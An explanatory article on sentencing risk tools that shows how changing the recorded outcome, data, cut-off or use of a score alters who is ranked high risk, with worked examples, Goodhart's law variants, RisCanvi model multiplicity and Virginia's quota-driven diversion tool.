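# Keeping a sentencing algorithm's goal fixed when its outcome measures change

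## What sentencing risk tools are and what they are meant to achieve

A sentencing risk tool is a scoring method for estimating how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime. Probation officers, judges, prison staff and parole boards consult the scores when they decide who goes to prison, who gets treatment and how closely to supervise someone in the community. Every tool has a stated purpose, set out by a law, an agency or the developer, such as protecting the public or rehabilitating offenders. Officials have no direct record of how dangerous someone is to the public, so developers build the tool to predict an event that officials do record, usually a new arrest or conviction. That event, the data, the score that counts as high and the decisions that depend on it can all change over the life of a tool, while the wording of the stated purpose may stay the same. Proxy drift is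 a convenient name for this, because the recorded event is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the purpose is about. A change in the event or in its use alters who is identified as high risk.

Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, dates the first research on parole prediction tools to the 1920s. Risk was central to American sentencing until the mid-1970s, when states began to reject it in favour of punishment for past conduct (Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*). Interest in risk revived as states reconsidered how much they used prison.

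### From facts to a category

Most of these tools are actuarial, meaning that their developers derived them from statistics on earlier offenders. The developers follow a group of people with past charges or convictions for a set period and record who had the outcome the tool is meant to predict. They then look for facts that were more common among those people, such as youth or a long record, and assign points to them. An official scoring a new case adds up the points. Cut-offs divide the totals into categories, typically low, medium and high.

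In 1928, Ernest Burgess devised a simple scoring method in which every factor counts the same, so being male might add one point and a prior conviction another. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck proposed in 1930 to give stronger predictors more points. According to Eaglin, most developers still prefer equal points because lay users find them easier, and the two methods predict about equally well. Some tools use only static factors, such as age at first offence, which treatment cannot change. Others, like the widely sold Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), add dynamic factors, such as addiction, which staff can try to change. *Risk Redux* (Monahan and Skeem, 2013) contrasts risk with these "criminogenic needs", which officials address in the hope of lowering risk.

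For a long time, probation and parole departments were almost the only users of risk tools. Now a score may also reach the judge through a pre-sentence report, either stated openly or included in the basis for a probation officer's recommendation. It can influence whether the sentence is prison or probation, how long it lasts and what conditions it carries. After sentencing, staff may use a score to set the level of supervision, and a parole board may use one when deciding on release.

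### What the score is for

Punishment has several purposes. Desert, or retribution, means punishing offenders in proportion to their blame for a past crime. The other main purposes are ways to prevent future crime. Incapacitation does this by confining the offender, deterrence by making the offender or other people fear the penalty, and rehabilitation by changing the offender. States usually list all of these purposes and let the judge choose among them. Officials who adopt risk tools tend to give narrower reasons, usually public safety, rehabilitation, and the allocation of scarce prison and programme places.

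The risk-need-responsivity (RNR) model is a theory of how to use risk scores for rehabilitation. Its risk principle matches the intensity of supervision and treatment to the person's risk. The needs principle directs treatment at the changeable factors most tied to offending, such as pro-criminal attitudes, criminal friends and substance abuse. The responsivity principle fits the style of treatment to how the person learns and what motivates them. *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (Casey, Warren and Elek, 2011), a guide for judges, warns against putting low-risk people in intensive programmes to help them before they get worse, which officials are often tempted to do. It cites research on more than 13,000 offenders in 53 community facilities, where most programmes were associated with less reoffending among high-risk people and more among low-risk people.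 In one programme, reoffending was 32 per cent lower among high-risk people and 29 per cent higher among low-risk people than in a comparison group. Low-risk people probably do worse because they mix with higher-risk people in such programmes and lose touch with jobs and family. The guide also reports a 26 per cent reduction in recidivism where programmes follow all three principles, though that figure comes from Andrews and Bonta, who created the LSI-R and had a stake in the result.

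A tool might rate a 24-year-old man high on both risk and need if he has a new conviction for burglary, four earlier convictions, a heroin habit, no job and friends who steal. A judge focused on public safety may treat this rating as a reason to impose the longest prison term the law allows, because the man cannot burgle houses while he is in prison. A judge focused on rehabilitation may instead see a reason for intensive treatment on probation, since Casey and colleagues report that incarceration without a behavioural programme does little to reduce reoffending and sometimes increases it. A federal judge could not lengthen a prison term to provide treatment, because the Supreme Court ruled that out in the *Tapia* case of 2011. Collins and Lynch (2014) reminded Maryland's sentencing commission of this ruling in *Decision Points for Risk Assessment Implementation*.

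When a risk tool is used to allocate resources, the outcome for a defendant with a high risk score depends on which resource is scarce. If prison beds are scarce, he gets one because of his score. If treatment places are scarce, he is among the first to be offered one under the risk principle. If the money is for moving low-risk people out of prison, he doesn't benefit from it.

The score estimates how likely he is to reoffend, but the judge needs to know how much prison or treatment would change that likelihood (the treatment effect). Eaglin finds that no predictive tool comes close to estimating this effect. Current tools do not even account for sentence length.

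Theories of sentencing disagree about whether a court should consider risk at all. Williamson's *As Congress Considers Sentencing Reform, What is the Role of Risk?* previews an article in which the law professor John Monahan and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem separate theories that rely on risk from theories that rule it out. A strict theory of just deserts rules it out, because a person's blame for a past burglary does not depend on the chance of a future one. Risk is central for utilitarians, who justify punishment by the crime it prevents. Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism" falls between the two, since desert sets the maximum sentence and the court may consider risk within that limit.

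Garrett and Monahan (2019) find in *Assessing Risk* that this hybrid underlies most uses of risk assessment in sentencing. They also see it in the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a template for state law. The revision would let judges give unusually low-risk offenders a community sentence or a shorter prison term.

The hybrid can treat equally culpable people differently. Frase's *Punishment Purposes* describes two first-time offenders who commit the same crime. One is remorseful, with strong family ties and a low risk of reoffending, and the other is much riskier. Giving the first probation and the second prison saves money and protects the public, and Frase accepts the unequal treatment within limits. Slobogin (2021) is more troubled by the opposite result in states with fixed sentence ranges, where even low-risk offenders often receive long prison terms. Kern and Bergstrom, two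 practitioners who support the tools, grant that considering risk "does represent a shift in the purposes of sentencing" (quoted in Erin Collins, *Punishing Risk*, 2018).

Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, see little evidence that one validated instrument predicts violence better than another. They therefore advise choosing a tool based on whether the aim is to assess risk or to reduce it.

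### The chain from purpose to decision

Six links connect a sentencing risk tool's purpose to what happens to a person. The memo in which Collins and Lynch advised Maryland on whether and how to build a tool illustrates these links.

| Link | What it means | Maryland proposal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What the law, agency or developer says the tool is for | Divert nonviolent offenders from prison without compromising public safety |
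| Target outcome | The event or quality the purpose is about | Reoffending |
| Recorded outcome | The event in the data that stands in for it | Time until first new arrest |
| Score | The points that predict the recorded outcome | A total from facts about the person, record and offence |
| Cut-off | The score that separates one category from the next | The line between low risk and the rest |
| Decision | What officials do with the category | A community sentence in place of prison |

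Any link can break. The first row already has a break, because the commission's subcommittee favoured targeting "nonviolent" offenders without deciding whether the word described the current offence or the whole record, or whether burglary counted as nonviolent. The gap between the second row and the third is the difference between committing a crime and being arrested for one. Collins and Lynch acknowledge that the first arrest may not follow the first offence, and that police may arrest the wrong person. They recommended arrest anyway, partly because the state's criminal history records were much less complete for court proceedings than for arrests. When such errors affect some kinds of people more than others, they are a form of label bias, and more data will not average them out.

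Recidivism, the usual word for reoffending, therefore means in practice whichever recorded outcome an agency has chosen to count, over whatever period.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Suppose a tool sorts 100 people into three categories, and two years later researchers check which of them the police have rearrested.

| Category | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
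| Low | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| High | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The base rate, the share of the whole group with the recorded outcome, is 30 per cent. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. If the developers told courts to expect a rate of 40 per cent in the medium category, the tool is well calibrated there, because 12 of the 30 people in that category, or 40 per cent, had the recorded outcome.

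AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 30 who were rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the other 70, with a tie counting as half. Of the 2,100 possible pairs, the rearrested person scores higher in 1,359 and ties in 532, so the AUC is (1,359 + 266) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.77. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Eaglin, relying on a 2006 source, puts most tools between 0.60 and 0.80.

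A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. If the same tool were used in a county where the share rearrested in each category is half as large, its AUC would fall only to about 0.73, but every percentage the court received would be twice the actual rearrest rate. This is one reason for revalidation, which means testing a tool again on newer or local data.

Any cut-off can produce two kinds of error. If a court treats only the high category as too risky to divert, 7 people are false positives, whom it does not divert although they would not have been rearrested. Another 17 are false negatives, whom it diverts and the police rearrest. If the court lowers the cut-off to include the medium category, false negatives fall to 5 and false positives rise to 25, although the people, the scores and the AUC stay the same. A false negative may mean a new victim, while a false positive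 deprives someone of liberty and costs the public money. Eaglin sees no neutral way to balance these harms, which makes the cut-off a judgement about how much risk a society will tolerate.

None of these measures tests whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Guidelines from the CSG Justice Center, part of the Council of State Governments, define accuracy as how well results predict the outcomes "they were designed to predict". A tool can score well by that standard even if the outcome it predicts is a poor match for the stated purpose.

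### The case for tools, and the choices inside them

Practitioners who favour the tools compare them with what judges would do without them. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, say there is overwhelming evidence that structured methods are more accurate than unaided judgement and more consistent from one assessor to the next. Everyone answers the same questions, and the same scoring rules apply to all. The evidence on accuracy is better than the evidence on consistency, at least for the American tools in their review, where only 2 of 53 studies tested whether different assessors gave the same person similar ratings. For most of the instruments, they found only one or two American studies of predictive accuracy, often by the developers. Consistent scores also do not guarantee consistent sentences. Garrett and Monahan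 found that Virginia judges varied widely in how often they gave low-risk offenders the alternative sentence that the state's tool recommended.

A common objection is that group statistics cannot fairly decide an individual case. Desmarais and Singh themselves caution that a 60 per cent score describes the people in the original study who had that score, 40 per cent of whom did not reoffend, and cannot show whether a new person will. Collins and Lynch reply that courts reason from groups to individuals every day. A judge without a tool does so from memory and experience, in ways that nobody can inspect. Their reply seems right, but it defends a score only as one piece of information among others, and they would still let the judge decide how to use it.

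Eaglin argues that when developers build a tool, they make decisions about sentencing policy that legislatures and courts have often left open, because they choose the data and define recidivism. The developers of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS) built its community supervision tool using data on 681 adults referred to probation. They considered convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules as outcomes, but chose arrest within one year. Waiting for convictions would have made the study longer. The team behind the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a Canadian tool, chose criminal charges for violence over five years, and also counted acts inside institutions that research assistants thought would have led to charges outside. Both choices are defensible, but "recidivist" means something different in each tool. Even careful readers can confuse the definitions. Eaglin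 describes the ORAS outcome in one place as arrest for a new crime and in another as including technical violations, which are breaches of supervision rules without a new crime.

Developers also have a statistical reason to predict broader outcomes. If only 45 people in a sample of 10,000 commit murder, a developer will learn little about predicting murder. The obvious remedy is to predict something more common, such as any violent offence or any arrest. This raises the base rate and makes modelling easier, but it also means that the score counts a missed appointment or a minor theft more like an assault.

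Older sentencing rules also involved value judgements, but a reader can see them. For example, the text of a mandatory penalty law includes the fact that triggers the penalty. Collins and Lynch praise actuarial tools as transparent, and a published checklist does show how officials apply the points. Eaglin objects to the earlier choice of what the points should predict, which the checklist does not show. In some states that choice conflicts with the law. Minnesota bars judges from considering offences that did not lead to conviction, and Indiana bars them from considering acquittals. Eaglin found that both states nonetheless permitted sentencing tools that count prior arrests, regardless of how the charges ended.

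## How changing the recorded outcome changes what a score selects for

A risk tool ranks people by the outcome its developers chose to predict. Let X be the facts about a person that the tool uses, such as age and criminal record. Let Y* be the target outcome, here committing a new offence, and let Y be the recorded outcome, here rearrest. A court wants to know P(Y* given X), the chance that such a person will reoffend. The developers have data only on Y, so their model estimates P(Y given X), the chance that police will rearrest such a person.

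Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, connect the two by assuming that police arrest only people who have really offended. The chance of rearrest is then a product:

P(Y given X) = P(Y* given X) × d(X)

Here d(X), the chance of detection, is the chance that an offence by someone with those facts leads to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues call people who offend without an arrest "hidden recidivists". They concede that a world without false arrests is implausible. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a general formula that allows for errors in both directions. It adds a second term, the chance of not offending multiplied by the chance that someone who doesn't offend is arrested anyway. The simpler product is enough to show how a ranking can change.

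### Two invented people

Suppose person A has a 0.40 chance of offending over the next two years, and person B has a 0.30 chance. Police patrol B's area heavily, so an offence by B has a 0.80 chance of leading to arrest, compared with 0.50 for A. An arrest has a 0.60 chance of leading to conviction for A and a 0.40 chance for B. Each may also return to custody for a technical violation without an arrest, with a probability of 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. These numbers are invented.

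| Outcome | Person A | Person B | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending (target outcome) | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| Rearrest | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | B |
| Conviction | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.096 | A |
| Rearrest or technical recommitment | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34 | B |

A probation department with one place in intensive supervision might give it to the person with the higher risk score. That person is B if the tool predicts rearrest and A if it predicts conviction. The department can describe its purpose as public safety in either case.

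Ranking by conviction gives the same order as ranking by offending here only because B's low conviction rate happens to offset the high arrest rate. If prosecutors won 60 per cent of B's cases too, B's chance of conviction would be 0.144 and B would rank first again.

Even a perfect record of offending would not be enough to decide who should get a place on a rehabilitation programme. If the programme would cut A's chance of offending from 0.40 to 0.38 and B's from 0.30 to 0.20, a department that wants to prevent as much crime as possible should choose B, although A is more likely to offend. The probabilities in the table do not include these treatment effects, which take a different kind of study to estimate.

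### When the ranking survives

If the chance of detection is the same for everyone, ranking people by their chance of rearrest (the recorded outcome) gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of offending (the target outcome), because every probability is multiplied by the same number. The order also stays the same when detection varies, as long as the chance of rearrest is a strictly increasing function of the chance of offending.

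B ranks above A on rearrest, despite being less likely to offend, if 0.30 × d(B) is greater than 0.40 × d(A). This requires d(B) ÷ d(A) to exceed 0.40 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.33. In the example the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.50, or 1.6, so the order reverses. Much smaller differences in policing can reorder people whose risks are close. If B's chance of offending were 0.38, a detection rate 6 per cent higher than A's would be enough.

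Menon and colleagues prove that a ranking fitted to error-prone records can still be right for the true outcome if, roughly, the error rate depends only on a person's true risk and is highest for the most uncertain cases. There is also a limit on how the two kinds of error may differ. These conditions describe people labelling blurred handwriting reasonably well, which is close to what they tested, but they describe policing poorly because the chance of arrest also depends on where someone lives and the type of offence. Even for violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that arrests are not a random sample of the offences committed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces bias in COMPAS, a widely used American tool, to people's decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

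Giving the model more information can make the problem worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. In their example, two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because heavier policing leads to more arrests per offence. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model will therefore make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offending.

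Their general rule is to leave out a fact if, among people who are alike in the other facts, it is associated with a higher chance of the recorded outcome but a lower chance of the target outcome, or the reverse. Developers can use their data to check how a fact relates to the recorded outcome, but they can't check how it relates to the target outcome without knowing who really offended. If the recorded outcome differs from the target only by independent random noise, more information generally helps, as the usual advice says.

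The same gap affects estimates of error rates. Measured against arrests, the tool in the earlier example of 100 people missed 17 of 30 recidivists, or 57 per cent, and wrongly flagged 7 of the 70 others. Suppose that 10 of those 70 offended undetected. If all 10 were in the low and medium categories, the tool actually missed 27 of 40 offenders, or 68 per cent. If the 10 instead included all 7 people it seemed to have flagged wrongly, it missed 20 of 40, or 50 per cent, and wrongly flagged no one. Fogliato and colleagues derive bounds of this kind and point out that the observed data generally cannot rule out the extremes.

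### Where the cut-off comes from

An official who has a probability still needs a cut-off. One way to set it is to compare the costs of the two errors. Let p be a person's chance of offending, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the person would not have offended. Leaving the person unflagged has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

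(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, or p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and shows that the cut-off depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. The cut-off is 0.50 if the two errors are equally bad, 1 ÷ 4.5 (about 0.22) if a false negative is 3.5 times as bad as a false positive, and 1 ÷ 11 (about 0.09) if it is ten times as bad.

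A cut-off of 0.22 flags both A and B when applied to the chance of offending, only B when applied to rearrest, neither when applied to conviction, and both when applied to rearrest or technical recommitment. To get the intended decisions from rearrest data, the official would have to multiply the cut-off by each person's chance of detection, which gives 0.11 for A and 0.18 for B. Nobody knows those chances for real people. Even if the chance of detection were the same for everyone, which would preserve the ranking, the cut-off would still need to change.

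Even a correct decision to imprison someone who would have offended uses money and takes away liberty. Elkan's full formula accounts for this. If imprisoning someone counts as a loss of 1 whether or not they would have offended, an offence counts as a loss of 3.5, and prison always prevents the offence, the cut-off rises from 0.22 to 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29.

An agency can also set the cut-off by quota, deciding how many people it can put in the high category and working down the ranking until the places run out. Virginia's sentencing tool, for example, began with a quota for diverting offenders from prison. A cost-based cut-off fixes the level of risk and lets the number of people vary. Under a quota, the level of risk depends on who else is on the list, so someone with a 0.24 chance of rearrest may be high risk one year and medium the next. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018)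 defends choosing an acceptable level of risk on the ground that people with similar risks then receive similar treatment.

Philadelphia's probation department tried to design its risk tool by weighing two kinds of error against each other, but ended up with something close to a quota. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe how they built the tool, which has sorted new probation cases into three levels of supervision since 2009. The department's leaders first judged that missing one serious offender was as bad as closely supervising ten people who did not need it. A model built on that ten-to-one ratio put far more people in the high category than officers could supervise, which the leaders had estimated at about 15 per cent of cases. By the third version of the model, the high category held 15.7 per cent of cases, and the ratio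 had fallen to about 2.6 to one.

The figure of 2.6 is the 11,700 false positives in the construction data divided by the 4,468 false negatives. It is not quite the same as the cost ratio in Elkan's formula, which concerns the person exactly at the cut-off. Staffing seems to have lowered the figure more than any new view of how harmful a missed offender is.

Capacity also influenced what the tool predicted. Early experimental models forecast "murderous conduct", meaning a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years. When the department prepared to use the forecasts on real cases, it wanted to include other serious crimes, so the partners added aggravated assault, robbery and sexual offences. But the high category had room for only 15 per cent of cases, so they needed an outcome that fewer than 15 per cent of people would have. In the data for the third model, 9.7 per cent had it.

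### Four kinds of change

Philadelphia changed the definition of its outcome when it moved from murderous conduct to serious crime. This kind of change is the easiest to notice because someone has to write the new definition down. The population, the recording practice and the use of the score can also change while the definition stays the same.

Recording practice changes when police or courts become more or less likely to record the same behaviour. If police start patrolling A's neighbourhood more heavily, so that A's chance of detection rises from 0.50 to 0.70, then A's chance of rearrest rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and passes B's 0.24, even though neither person's chance of offending has changed. A model refitted to new arrests would rank A first, while the old model would still rank B first.

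The population changes when the people a tool assesses differ from those in the data used to build it. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) studied 1,057 people who had grown up in Chicago neighbourhoods. They fitted models to data on those born between 1979 and 1988, then used the models to predict arrests between ages 17 and 24 among those born in the mid-1990s. Arrests in the city had fallen steeply by the time the younger group reached those ages. A model with a few standard predictors overestimated the younger group's chance of arrest by 89 per cent, and one with 35 predictors overestimated it by 56 per cent.

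The ranking of people changed as well. Montana and colleagues compared the quarter of the younger group that the old models rated riskiest with the quarter rated riskiest by models fitted to the younger group itself. On average, the two quarters shared only 53 per cent of their members. Chance probably accounts for part of the difference because the sample was so small. The participants also came from the general population, so the figures may not apply to convicted offenders.

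If only the base rate had changed, the correction would be simple. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when an outcome becomes rarer but the people who have it, and those who do not, otherwise look the same as before. If the base rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15, for instance, an estimate of 0.40 becomes about 0.22, and everyone keeps their place in the ranking. This correction would not have been enough in Chicago, because the strength of the predictors had changed too. Growing up with a single caregiver, for example, predicted arrest much more strongly in the younger group. Earlier research on the same people attributed the fall in arrests about equally to behaviour and to policing, so the population and recording practice can change at the same time.

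The use of a score can change even if the model does not. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on sentence conditions and plan rehabilitation. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites press reports of cases in which prosecutors used a prisoner's original high score to oppose parole after prison staff had lowered the rating and given reasons. In the invented example, a change of use would do the most damage if a department that had picked A for confinement used the same ranking to fill its rehabilitation programme.

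### Goodhart's law

Acting on a measure can also weaken its link to the goal. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

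Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is cheating, though people often take it to be a law about cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the connection between a measure and its goal can break down, and only the adversarial variant requires someone to game the measure.

Selecting on an imperfect measure is enough to produce the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It will get tall players who are, on average, less exceptional at basketball than in height. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the people with the highest measurements tend to have positive errors. If the goal and the error vary equally, someone two points above average on the measure is on average only one point above average on the goal. Similarly,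 a list of the people most likely to be rearrested will contain too many people with a high chance of detection. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

The extremal variant also arises from selection alone. It occurs when the measure follows the goal well over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A developer might find that each extra conviction adds to risk among people with up to ten convictions, and give points accordingly. People with forty convictions would then get very high scores, even if most of those people were old and had nearly stopped offending.

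The harm from strong selection depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is very weak when errors follow a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, higher measurements are associated with worse results among the top cases. A probability of rearrest cannot exceed 1, so this finding is more relevant to measures with no upper limit, such as a count of past arrests.

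In the causal variant, officials break the connection by intervening. Suppose the department puts B under intensive supervision because of a high score. B now has more appointments to miss, so the chance of a technical recommitment rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and the chance of rearrest or technical recommitment rises from 0.34 to 0.44. B is no more likely to commit a crime, but if the department then revalidates the tool, B's high score will look even more justified. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even when officials understood the original relationship perfectly.

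The adversarial variant requires another person or organisation with different aims. A defendant might learn which interview answers lower the score, or a probation officer might slant the answers to get a client into a programme. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this variant incentives that backfire, called cobra effects after a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India supposedly led people to breed them. A probation department paid to reduce recommitments could earn the money by no longer reporting missed appointments.

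A change of definition doesn't fit any of the four headings. When an agency switches from rearrest to conviction, the measure changes because the agency replaced it, not because pressure degraded it. The ranking may change on the first day, before anyone has had time to respond.

### Many scores for one outcome

Even if an agency could prevent all these changes, the recorded outcome would not determine each person's score. Many models can predict the same outcome about equally well, and they may disagree about individuals. Singh and Castillo tested how much this matters for RisCanvi.

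The tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner to predict whether, within five years of release, they will commit a crime that returns them to prison to serve a sentence. Singh and Castillo kept this outcome. They rejected rearrest because a court has not reviewed the arrest and because arrest rates often differ between groups. Working with researchers at Catalonia's justice department, they turned the legal rules for counting a return to prison into an algorithm and corrected it until its results matched the researchers' own. They used the algorithm to classify 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, then built new models from the earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

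Each model was a simple points system in which worse facts could never lower the score. Singh and Castillo ran their search from ten random starting points. They kept models whose error rate was within 0.01 of the best model's from the same starting point, and whose error rates differed about as little between demographic groups as the search could achieve. The 78 models they kept gave quite different weights to the same facts.

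Two models picked at random agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether a person would return to prison. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people. For the other 30 per cent or so, roughly 560 people, at least one model predicted a return and at least one did not. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

Models can be similarly accurate and still agree less often than these did. Suppose each of 78 models is wrong about 30 per cent of people, and the errors are spread as evenly as possible, so that about 30 per cent of the models are wrong about each person. Under Singh and Castillo's formula, two models would then agree on only about 57 per cent of people. The real models agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. The search covered only one type of model, and not exhaustively, so other equally accurate models might disagree about more people.

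For someone near the cut-off, the category can therefore depend on which of these models the prison uses. Singh and Castillo warn that if the model changes between two assessments, a prisoner's progress may not show in the score, because the new model may give less weight to what improved.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the 2019 releases, a single points system wrongly flagged 43 per cent of the people who did not return to prison and missed 17 per cent of those who did. The lowest-score rule wrongly flagged 28 per cent and missed 31 per cent. Singh and Castillo think the rule succeeded partly because lowering scores helps offset an imbalance in the data used to build the models. For releases from 2015 to 2018, these data included people who had already returned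 to prison but nobody who had stayed out, because the five-year follow-up was not yet over.

Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy for people who return to prison and for people who do not, was about 70 per cent for the single models and 71 per cent for the lowest-score rule. This small difference gives an agency little reason to prefer either. To choose between them, it would have to decide how many missed returns it would accept to avoid wrongly predicting that someone will return.

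## Virginia: a risk score built to divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison

A government that sets a quota can avoid stating how many reoffenders it would accept missing to spare one person from being wrongly predicted to reoffend. Virginia's legislature chose a quota in 1994 as part of a sentencing law. The law abolished parole, made offenders serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences and lengthened prison terms for violent crime. Legislators expected the longer terms to fill the prisons, so they wanted cheaper punishments for some people convicted of nonviolent felonies. They assigned a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to choose these people. The commission also maintains the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines.

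### Two goals in one statute

The law (reproduced by FindLaw) required the commission to build a tool to predict "the relative risk that a felon will become a threat to public safety". The commission then had to apply the tool to nonviolent felons and decide, "with due regard for public safety needs", whether courts could place 25 per cent of them in alternative sanctions. If that share or a higher one was feasible, the commission had to make it a goal of the guidelines.

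One goal concerns safety and the other the use of prison places. Assessing "relative" risk requires only a ranking. "Due regard" suggests that some level of danger would be too high, but the law does not specify that level.

The law also left the commission to decide which group of offenders the 25 per cent referred to. Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues evaluated the tool for the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, in *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (2002). They call the goal ambiguous, because more than a quarter of property and drug offenders already received sentences such as probation. Read literally, the goal would have required no change. The commission took it to mean a quarter of those who would otherwise be locked up. It limited the tool to drug, fraud and larceny (theft) offenders for whom the guidelines recommended prison or jail. It excluded anyone who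 had sold an ounce or more of cocaine. It also excluded burglars, after finding that they were among the most likely to reoffend. The law itself ruled out people with a violent felony on their record.

The statutory list of "alternative sanctions" includes fines, probation and home confinement, but also time in a local jail. Someone facing prison therefore counts as diverted if the judge imposes a jail term, which in Virginia lasts up to 12 months, instead of a longer prison term. In the pilot, the most common sentence for diverted people, at about 39 per cent, combined jail, supervised probation and court costs.

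### How the quota set the cut-off

To build the first version, the commission's staff studied people released from custody in 1991 and 1992 and checked who were convicted of a new felony within three years. After assigning points, they looked for the score that a quarter of offenders would fall at or below, and found that it was nine. About one in eight people with nine points or fewer had been reconvicted, and the commission judged that safe enough.

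Virginia first chose the share of eligible offenders to divert, and that share determined how much risk counted as low. A cut-off based on the harm errors cause would start from the level of risk instead. If every offender's chance of reconviction had been twice as high, the same people would have made up the lowest quarter, and the tool would still have labelled them low risk, with a one in four chance of reconviction. Pennsylvania later defined its risk categories in relative terms too.

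Officials set the cut-off score to meet the quota, then apply the same cut-off to later offenders. The share of eligible offenders who score low enough for diversion can therefore rise or fall.

### Three versions of the tool

The commission began testing the tool in six of the state's 31 judicial circuits in December 1997, introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002, and replaced that version with two separate tools in 2013. The table draws mainly on the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2012 Annual Report*.

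| | Pilot, 1997 | Statewide, 2002 | Two tools, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | New felony conviction | New felony conviction | New felony conviction |
| Follow-up | Three years from release | Three years from release | Three years from release |
| Sample | 1,513 people released in 1991–92 | 668 people sentenced in 1996 | 1,509 people sentenced in fiscal years 2005 and 2006 |
| Factors | Eleven, including age, sex, job, marriage, acting alone, adult record and juvenile custody | Nine, including age, sex, job, marriage, type of offence and record | Five in each tool, covering age, sex and record, with no job or marriage |
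| Highest score that earns a recommendation | 9 | 35, later 38 | 15 for drugs, 31 for larceny and fraud |
| Intended share recommended | 25% | 25% | About the same as under the old tool |
| Reconvicted among those recommended | About 12% | 12.4% | 11.7% for drugs, 18.8% for larceny and fraud |

Ostrom and colleagues give the first sample as 2,013 people, not 1,513.

The recorded outcome barely changed in all this time. The only difference is that the commission describes the first study as counting convictions within three years, and the later ones as counting arrests within three years that led to a conviction, even if the conviction came later. Counting only felony convictions greatly affected what qualified as "reoffending". Of 962 people who left Virginia's prisons in 1993, 22.4 per cent had a new felony conviction within three years, but 49.3 per cent had a new arrest of some kind.

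The share of people recommended for diversion changed much more. In 2003 the legislature asked whether the tool could identify more people who posed little risk. The commission found that it could raise the cut-off from 35 to 38 without significantly increasing risk. By fiscal year 2011, the tool was recommending diversion for 53 per cent of the people assessed.

The new cut-off can explain only a little of this increase. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that it affected too few defendants for them to measure its effects. Another cause was missing information. The 2002 tool added points for people who had not worked regularly or who had reached 26 without marrying. Officials usually took these facts from pre-sentence reports, but courts were ordering fewer of them. The commission's policy was to add no points when an answer was unknown,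 so some people got a recommendation because this information was missing. In fiscal year 2011, more than 900 forms, or 14.2 per cent, lacked it. These two causes may not account for the whole rise.

The commission dropped both questions from the 2013 tools. But when it set the new cut-offs, it aimed to recommend about the same share of offenders as the old tool did at the time. The old tool was recommending 61.3 per cent of drug offenders and 42.6 per cent of larceny and fraud offenders, and the new cut-offs gave 63.2 and 41.6 per cent. The commission's target was therefore based on rates that were partly the result of blank answers. The law allowed this because it permits a goal above 25 per cent.

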